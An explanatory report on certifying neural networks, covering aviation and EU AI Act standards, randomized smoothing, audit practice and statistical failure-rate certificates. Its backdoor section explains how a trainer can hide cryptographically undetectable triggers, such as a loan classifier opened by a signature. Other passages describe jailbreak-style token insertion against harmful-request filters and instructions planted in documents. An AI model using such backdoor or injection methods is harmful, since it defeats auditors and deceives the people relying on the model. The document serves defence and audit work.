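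Even when both conditions hold, the bound limits only the average error, so a network could fail in every rare tail chase and still meet the bound. Test sets of a realistic size are also far too small to show that a network meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures, about one in $10^9$ flight hours.

### DO-333 and the missing standard for AI

Aviation already has rules for using proofs. DO-333, published in 2011, supplements DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft. It lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Applicants must also justify every assumption, and they still have to run tests on the target computer.

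Several verifiers in VNN-COMP would have trouble meeting the soundness condition. DO-178C poses a deeper problem because it expects developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a neural network serves. A proof under DO-333 can show that the network has a certain property, but not which requirement each weight serves.

A new standard is supposed to fill the gap. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard for developing aeronautical products that use AI and getting them approved. The draft was open for comments from August to mid-September 2025. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether a final version has been published.

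EASA is writing its own rules in the meantime. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act obliges EU lawmakers to take these requirements into account in aviation rules, but does not apply them to aircraft directly. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the proposal's subjects.

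EASA's 2025 proposal is a general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency was moving towards these domain-specific requirements in September 2026. For collision avoidance, the requirements could make applicants show that aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter, under stated assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders. Otherwise each applicant could choose properties of individual outputs that its own network happens to satisfy.

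## Robustness certificates for classifiers and the EU AI Act

Exact solvers can prove properties of small neural networks used in aircraft but often fail on networks that process photographs. Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any size because it does not analyse the classifier's inner workings. It protects against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand such attacks, so a certificate could help show compliance, although the law covers many more threats than the certificate does.

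### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$, such as a neural network that labels photographs. To label a picture, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common label. It draws the noise separately for every colour value in each copy, from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

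Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under this noise, and every other label has at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same label to every picture within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. The cautious choice $p_B = 1 - p_A$ simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$.

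The distance is the L2 norm, calculated by squaring the change in each colour value on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), adding up the squares and taking the square root. The pictures within distance $R$ form a ball around the original, and the adversary model is an attacker who may pick any picture in that ball.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine the classifier that would help the attacker most. It gives a wrong label to only 1% of the noisy copies, and all of these lie in the direction in which the attacker wants to push the picture. They start 2.326 standard deviations away, because 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. As the attacker pushes the picture by a distance $d$, the share of noisy copies that keep the right label falls to

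$$\Phi\big(2.326 - d/0.5\big).$$

The worst-case classifier gives the right label with probability 91% after a push of 0.5 and 63% after a push of 1. At 1.16 the probability falls to 50%, and the right label may lose the vote. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumption about how $f$ works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

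### What a radius of 1.16 covers

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. The certificate in the example covers only some of the changes that people would never notice.

| Change to the picture | L2 distance | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 of a grey level on every value | 1.16 | Up to this limit |
| One grey level on half of the values | 1.08 | Yes |
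| One grey level on every value | 1.52 | No |
| One pixel from black to pure red | 1.00 | Yes |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| A white sticker over 1% of a black picture | 39 | No |

The random noise typically moves the picture by about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius. The classifier can tolerate this because random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, the one an attacker would choose, so a low failure rate under random noise does not guarantee robustness against an attacker.

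### Sampling error and certified accuracy

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. To establish a limit of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must get that label. The procedure gives a certificate only if the lower limit is above one half.

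The chance of a false certificate is capped at 0.1% per picture, so a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones. This part of the guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about how the pictures are distributed, because the tester generates the noise and can ensure that the draws are independent.

The number of copies also limits the radius that the tester can certify. The table shows the largest possible radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ at this confidence, which is reached when every copy gets the same label.

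| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Using only 100 copies to label a picture took 0.15 seconds, but $g$ then returned no label for 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make $g$ return no label far more often with a change just inside the certified radius. A regulator should therefore ask what the product does when $g$ returns no label, since a car can't ignore an object that its classifier failed to label.

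The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. If a maker certifies $g$ but sells the faster base classifier $f$, which omits the noise and the vote, the product has no guarantee. An inspector can check in the code which classifier the product runs.

Researchers summarise performance with certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that $g$ labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet pictures.

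| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure for a radius of 0.5 to 71%. They used an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. At 71%, nearly three in ten pictures still have no certified correct label, even against an attacker who may change each value by an average of only a third of a grey level. Both results predate the image models of 2025 and 2026. Smoothing works with any classifier, so better models can raise certified accuracy without a new theorem. A regulator should therefore have current models measured before setting a minimum.

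### Attackers outside the ball

A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal, which puts the image far outside the ball. Moving the camera can have an even larger effect. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value from 0 to 1 or back, a distance of 388, although people would see the same stripes.

This certificate doesn't apply outside the ball, though the classifier may still be correct there. Other certificates cover some of these attackers. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites separate methods for patches and for transformations of the whole image. A certificate for rotations might hold for every angle up to 5 degrees but not cover a sticker.

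Smoothing can also protect against tampering with the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to attacks that change training labels, and presents smoothing as a general method that works with different kinds of noise. The tester has to choose noise that suits the attack, so somebody must first decide which attacks matter. For a street camera, stickers and bad viewing angles are probably more realistic threats than an attacker who can change every pixel of the digital image.

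### Certificates for language models

Text has no pixel brightness, so certificates for language models need another way to limit an attacker's changes. In 2020 Mao Ye and colleagues adapted smoothing to text by randomly replacing words with synonyms. Their certificate covers attacks that swap words for others on a fixed list. It might cover a change from "film" to "movie", but not a new sentence with the same meaning.

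In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed another method, erase-and-check, to protect a filter that detects harmful requests. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter. The method runs the filter on the full text and on 20 shorter versions, removing one more token from the end each time. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so if the filter would catch the original, the method also catches the altered version.

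This is a real proof, but it takes a lot of computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a text of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to block a harmless request by mistake. The certificate doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form.

Neither method covers an attacker who rewords the whole request or translates it into another language. To cover rewording, a certificate would need a precise definition of "the same meaning", which is much harder to write than a limit on pixel changes. An attacker may also put instructions into a web page or document that the model reads later, and the people who wrote the model's intended instructions may never see that text.

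### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It does not set a number for any of these. Providers who break their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that lawyers and engineers use "robustness" differently. In machine learning the term covers both accidents and attacks, but in the Act it covers only accidents, and attacks come under cybersecurity.

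| Cause of the wrong output | Term in machine learning | Term in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital replaces its X-ray machine, or a sensor is noisy | Non-adversarial robustness | Robustness, Article 15(4) |
| Somebody alters a picture to fool the classifier | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |

A "robustness certificate" from randomized smoothing is therefore mainly evidence of cybersecurity in the legal sense. The theorem also covers accidental changes within the certified radius, but a new X-ray machine will usually change images by far more than that, so the certificate does very little to show robustness under Article 15(4).

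The legal definitions are not entirely consistent either. According to Nolte and colleagues, the EU's older Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to include protection against accidental threats. The AI Act defines its own cybersecurity requirement more narrowly, but accepts certificates issued under the older law as evidence of meeting it.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole AI systems, while most research on robustness concerns models. A smoothing certificate covers the picture that enters the classifier, after a camera has taken it and other software has cropped, resized and compressed it. An attacker may act before any of these steps, and a change made there could differ in size from the change the theorem covers. The Act also leaves "lifecycle" and "consistent" performance undefined, so it is unclear how often a provider would have to repeat the certification.

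### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, already describes how developers can use proofs about neural networks. The developer defines the system precisely, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement and runs a formal method, which produces a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

The developer must also define the domain, the set of possible inputs, by clear attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and the share of the face that must be visible. To claim stability, that the output stays the same when the input changes, the developer must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The claim has to hold throughout the stated domain, not just for a set of examples. Two networks can be compared only on the same task, domain and objective,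 so a certificate for stickers can't be compared with one for rotations.

ISO/IEC distinguish local from global properties. A global property covers every possible input, which is practical for collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning such as distance or speed. For photographs, developers usually have to settle for local properties, such as "this picture of a car is still a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees", and the guarantee does not extend to other pictures.

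Two different photographs are usually much more than 1.16 apart, so a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every ball that the maker certified by smoothing during testing. The maker can certify each new photograph in service, which is slow, or report the certified accuracy on a test set. The second option again assumes that photographs in service come from the same distribution as the test set.

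The standard sets no minimum radius for a stability claim, so a developer could meet its requirements by proving stability only for changes too small to matter. A draft third part of the series covers statistical methods. Randomized smoothing probably fits better there, since it relies on an estimate from samples.

### The European standards and the new dates

The AI Act's presumption of conformity needs a harmonised European standard, and none yet covers accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Work on robustness seems to be at an early stage. The German standards body, DIN, lists accuracy and robustness as parts 4 and 5 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* and gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for both.

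The planned subject of part 2 has changed. In a non-binding guide, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, tells providers that part 2 will cover accuracy and robustness. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, shows part 2 as covering transparency. A provider who relied on the Spanish guide would be waiting for the wrong document on accuracy and robustness.

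Work on a cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15(5). It covers poisoned training data, poisoned models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidential information and flaws in models. For each, it includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the problem, and to limit the damage. It also has clauses on what attackers know and on the criteria for passing a test. The public could comment in Germany until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

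The draft warns that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a system, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft therefore allows a smoothing certificate but doesn't require one. This seems sensible, because a compulsory L2 certificate would push providers to defend against tiny pixel changes even where stickers or poisoned data are the greater danger.

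*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned standards are too general. Robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system has to withstand and where it operates. The paper proposes standards in several layers, so that general rules can lead to tests for a particular use. An X-ray classifier might need testing on images from several machines, and a road-sign classifier on signs with stickers and snow on them.

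The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, and that the committee will then address the comments in the next version. A known mistake could therefore stay in the first version, and products that followed it might still receive the presumption of conformity.

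EU lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules, due to apply from August 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. It appeared on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028.

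Article 15 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Article 55 sets separate requirements for those that pose systemic risks. According to a European Parliament Research report, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What auditors want from a robustness audit

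Without a finished standard, auditors have to decide for themselves what a robustness audit should include. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) searched the research literature, kept the 74 of 2,890 records that met their criteria, and derived 43 requirements in 16 categories. Then 128 practitioners rated every requirement and wrote 586 substantive comments.

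About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements had strong support. In response to comments, the researchers added a 44th requirement, about external components and supply chains, which the practitioners did not rate. The list seems reasonable to people in the field, but nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits, so we don't know whether an audit based on them would find more faults.

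According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a testable claim must state the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. For a smoothed classifier, a complete claim might be: "Version 3.1, using 10,000 noisy copies per picture, correctly labels at least 70% of pictures from this hospital, even if an attacker changes each picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.5." An auditor can check every part of this claim, whereas "certified robust" alone doesn't specify what to check.

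The evidence also depends on what auditors can access. With *black-box* access, they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. With *white-box* access, they can also see the model's weights and internal calculations. *Outside-the-box* access gives them documents, code, data and the developer's own test results.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even white-box access is not always enough if the company that trained the model is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a secret way to get any loan approved. It then sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

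The general result, like a proof in cryptography, assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. Under that assumption, a trainer can produce a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the output they want by slightly altering any input. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Every test that an auditor could realistically run on a large model is efficient in this sense.

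| | Auditor can only query the model | Auditor also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers from two fairly simple training methods |
| How the trainer hides the backdoor | A digital signature in the input opens it | The "random" numbers used in training contain a hidden pattern |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signature | Certain lattice problems, or problems of finding patterns in random data, are hard |

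In the first version, the classifier checks whether the small details of an input form a valid digital signature for the rest of it. If they do, it outputs the answer the attacker chose. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. Running more tests does not help, since a billion random inputs will almost certainly contain no valid signature. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

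The second version removes that clue. The trainer uses the agreed method and data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers at the start. Even an auditor who sees those numbers would have to solve the hard problem to tell them apart from honestly chosen ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features and for networks with a single hidden layer. They describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods, so it does not show that such a backdoor could be hidden from white-box auditors in every modern language model.

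The result also limits certificates. Suppose an honest training method produces a classifier that no small change to an input can fool, and a dishonest trainer produces one that looks the same but has a backdoor for every input. An efficient certifier can't tell them apart, so if it never makes false claims, it has to refuse both.

This argument does not apply to randomized smoothing, because smoothing changes the classifier. If the bank adds the noise and counts the votes itself, the theorem holds whether or not $f$ has a backdoor. No change to a certified input can alter the result if the changed input stays inside the ball. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the bank can only increase the noise so far before it ruins the accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence and warn that it does not give absolute immunity.

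### What this means for audits

The danger from a backdoor depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The training process has to learn the rule from those examples, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the rule too.

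Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack succeeded and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, the attack and the defender both did no better than chance. This is reassuring for a developer worried about outsiders poisoning the data. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who suspects a backdoor may not have. The result also doesn't cover trainers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

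When a supplier controls the training, a clean test report shows only that the auditors found no backdoor with the methods they tried. A regulator should not accept it as proof that the model has none. Training the model a little further after delivery does not reliably remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive it.

One proposal is to check the training itself. The client could supply the random numbers used in training, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, which currently takes much more computing than the training alone. These checks suit a client who specifies the whole training method and only rents computers. They are much harder to apply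 when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise, because then the trainer chooses the method. The auditor has to be involved before training starts, since records handed over afterwards could contain deliberately chosen numbers that look perfectly random.

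## A proposed statistical certificate for failure rates

An auditor who cannot supervise a model's training can still measure how often the finished model fails. *Bounding the Black Box*, an April 2026 paper by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes making this measurement a condition of approval. First, an authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the input domain, meaning the variations in light, noise or wording that the system has to handle. The developer then runs a statistical tool that tests the system on many inputs from that domain and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if this limit is no higher than the permitted probability.

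Article 15 of the AI Act sets no acceptable failure rate, and the proposal would force someone to choose one openly. Levy and Perl compare this rate to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Anyone could repeat the test with the same settings to confirm or refute the certificate. The tool needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside laboratory could run it without seeing the weights and rerun it after each update. The proposal is attractive if the tool can establish a failure rate as low as the authority wants.

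### How RoMA estimates rare failures

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes the basic tool, which examines one picture at a time. It makes about 1,000 copies of the picture with small random changes and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label for each copy. A copy counts as a failure if this confidence exceeds a threshold $c$, for example 60%. Less confident mistakes do not count because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when it is unsure, which an emergency brake has no time to do.

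Failures may be too rare to appear among 1,000 copies, so RoMA extrapolates. It fits a bell curve to the recorded confidences, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and calculates the share of the curve below the threshold:

$$\text{robustness score} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - m}{s}\right).$$

In one example, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gave a score of about 96%.

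This works only if the confidences follow a bell curve, and they did for fewer than 13% of the test pictures. For the others, RoMA replaces each confidence $x$ with $(x^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, the Box-Cox transformation, and picks the $\lambda$ that makes the results look most like a bell curve. It then checks the transformed values with the Anderson-Darling test, a standard test of normality. If they fail, RoMA returns no score, which happened for almost 10% of pictures in one experiment and 18% in another.

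Levy and Katz write that the test guarantees the soundness of the scores, but passing it only means the sample shows no clear departure from a bell curve. Suppose one copy in 10,000 falls in a small region where the network suddenly becomes confident in a wrong label. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of missing that region. The other copies' scores could fit a bell curve, and RoMA could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow region like this would falsely certify an unsafe system.

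For a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the threshold has to be six standard deviations above the mean. The most extreme of 1,000 copies is usually little more than three away, so the sample contains almost no information about the curve near the threshold. Even if the curve is exactly normal, a 2% error in the estimated standard deviation, which is typical for 1,000 copies, changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of about two.

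### From one picture to a whole category

A second tool averages these scores over a category of pictures, such as airplanes. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested it on a network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 pictures per category. The average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

To get a guarantee from an average, they used Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent measurements all lie within a range of width $w$, the chance that their average is too high by $t$ or more is at most

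$$e^{-2nt^2/w^2}.$$

A robustness score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so $w = 1$. With 100 pictures and the chosen tolerance of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 61%, which is too high to be useful. Levy and colleagues reported less than 0.16% for every category because they set $w$ to ten standard deviations of their measured scores. But Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, and a sample of 100 pictures is not enough to establish such a range.

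The justification for the narrower range again assumes a bell curve, which the 2021 results make doubtful. The airplane scores in that experiment had a mean of 99.1% and a standard deviation of 5.2%. A bell curve with these values would put 43% of the scores above 100%.

Even with the narrower range, the guarantee is only that the airplane score is above about 95%. gRoMA also skips every picture that the network misclassifies before any change, so these mistakes don't affect the score. In the experiment, they made up 6.3% of the test pictures. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 in perfect weather could therefore get a perfect score. A regulator would have to ask for the ordinary error rate as well.

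The papers also use $\delta$ for different things. RoMA uses it for the confidence threshold, gRoMA for the largest permitted change in confidence, and *Bounding the Black Box* for both the threshold and the acceptable failure probability. A certificate should state which meaning of $\delta$ applies.

### Accuracy within one percentage point

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's results differed from exact ones by less than 1%. Levy, Ashrov and Katz made the comparison in *Towards Robust LLMs* (2025), using an algorithm called Exact Count to get the exact results. It divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until it has calculated exactly what share of the space leads to failures. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks.

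| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

All six networks fail at least a tenth of the time. Counting the failures among 10,000 random inputs would usually be about as accurate, so the comparison does not test the extrapolation needed for rare failures. The two largest errors both made a network look safer than it was. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than $10^{-9}$, so this result cannot support a claim about failure rates that low.

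*Bounding the Black Box* gives the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks as an example of networks small enough for exact counting, but in the 2025 experiment Exact Count ran out of time on all five of them. RoMA estimated their failure rates at 0.8% to 2.8%, and nobody knows how accurate those estimates are.

### Redrawing the input domain

The same researchers tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the confidences followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they changed single letters to imitate typing errors, the confidences failed the test for a bell curve even after the transformation.

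RoMA's estimates were still close. It estimated the better version's robustness at 94.44%, and testing every possible typing error gave 94.61%. But more than 5% of the altered sentences failed, and at that rate an ordinary average is accurate without assuming a bell curve.

Levy and Perl accept that RoMA can give no formal guarantee in such cases. They suggest redefining the input domain until the results fit a bell curve again, for instance by testing synonyms instead of typing errors. The certificate would flag the inputs it no longer covers, and the authority might require full coverage for high-risk uses. The alternative is to test every input, which is feasible only for small domains.

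The authority chose the domain in the first stage because those inputs occur in real use. People will keep making typing errors, for example, whether or not the certificate covers them. If the developer can narrow the domain in the second stage because the tool does not work, the developer is again deciding what counts as safe. A developer who tries enough domains will also find some that pass the normality test by luck. The authority should at least have to approve a new domain before anyone sees its results. Often it would be simpler to count failures without assuming a normal distribution, which takes more samples but works for any distribution.

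### The braking example

To show how certification would work, Levy and Perl describe an automatic emergency brake that detects pedestrians with a neural network. They take the permitted failure rate from aviation, $10^{-9}$ per hour, and divide it among three conditions: glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. If condition $i$ applies for a share $\omega_i$ of the time and the system then fails at rate $P_i$, the requirement is

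$$\omega_1 P_1 + \omega_2 P_2 + \omega_3 P_3 \le 10^{-9}.$$

They treat sensor noise as always present, so its share is 1, but give no figures for glare or scratches. Suppose that glare affects 1% of driving hours and scratches 0.1%. The authority could then allow a failure rate of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ for noise, $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for glare and $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for scratches. Weighted by their shares, these rates add up to the limit of $10^{-9}$. If the car is sold in a sunnier country where glare affects 10% of hours, the total rises to $3.25 \times 10^{-9}$, more than three times the limit, although the network is the same. Somebody therefore has to measure the shares as carefully as the failure rates.

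The example contains no actual network, pictures or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and say it validates the method under realistic conditions, but they also list testing a real system as future work. The example shows what a developer would have to submit, but not whether any developer could produce it.

### How many samples a rate of one in a billion needs

Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance, for example for $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence. They do not give the number, so the figures below are a separate calculation. Assume that each sample is simply a pass or a failure and that the system passes every time. The tolerance $t$ can then be no larger than $10^{-9}$, and

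$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

At 1,000 pictures a second, this would take 73 million years. A much cheaper formula exists for tests without failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 10^{-9}$, this falls to 1% when

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{9},$$

which takes 53 days at the same speed.

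| Highest permitted failure rate | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples by the cheaper formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary here because it allows for results that vary as much as coin tosses, while a system that almost never fails gives almost the same result every time. Levy and Perl concede that it is conservative and might make developers abandon models that are safe enough. A regulator who liked the proposal could adopt the formula that needs fewer samples, or a similar one that tolerates a few failures. Allowing one failure raises the requirement for a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ to about 6.6 billion samples.

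In these numbers, $10^{-9}$ is a failure rate per picture, but in the braking example it is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If any wrong picture counts as a failure, the permitted rate per picture is $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$, and a test would need 170 trillion pictures without a failure. A large data centre could process that many, but nobody has that many independent photographs, and altered copies of a few thousand photographs would not be independent samples of what happens on roads.

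### Why aviation does not test software this way

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system meeting the aviation target, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems. They also point out that it excludes software faults.

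For software, the standards rely mainly on how developers specify, write and check it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Levy and Perl's number therefore comes from an industry that does not ask software developers to prove by sampling that they meet it.

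Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce the first failure. Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could be tested in 1.3 years, but a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second.

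Image classifiers are a partial exception, because many processors can work through stored pictures far faster than a camera takes them. That removes much of the computing problem, but the stored pictures still have to be representative of conditions on the road.

Littlewood and Strigini put the same difficulty in terms of belief. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

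$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours needs to have seen a billion already, or to have other strong reasons for confidence. Evidence about the development process can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it is not enough.

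The same arithmetic applies to cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites one of RAND's estimates, that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

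A regulator could choose a target that is feasible to test. An automatic emergency brake is a backup for a driver who usually brakes anyway, so failing to brake for one pedestrian in 10,000 might be acceptable. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that takes about 46,000 independent encounters without a failure, which a manufacturer with a large fleet could collect.

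### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl mention conformal prediction as a subject for future research. This method makes the system give a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of limiting how often a single answer is wrong. It does not assume a bell curve.

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that suggests diagnoses. It takes $n$ past patients whose diagnosis is known and gives each a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the system's output. To include the right diagnosis with probability $1 - \alpha$, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position

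$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than this.

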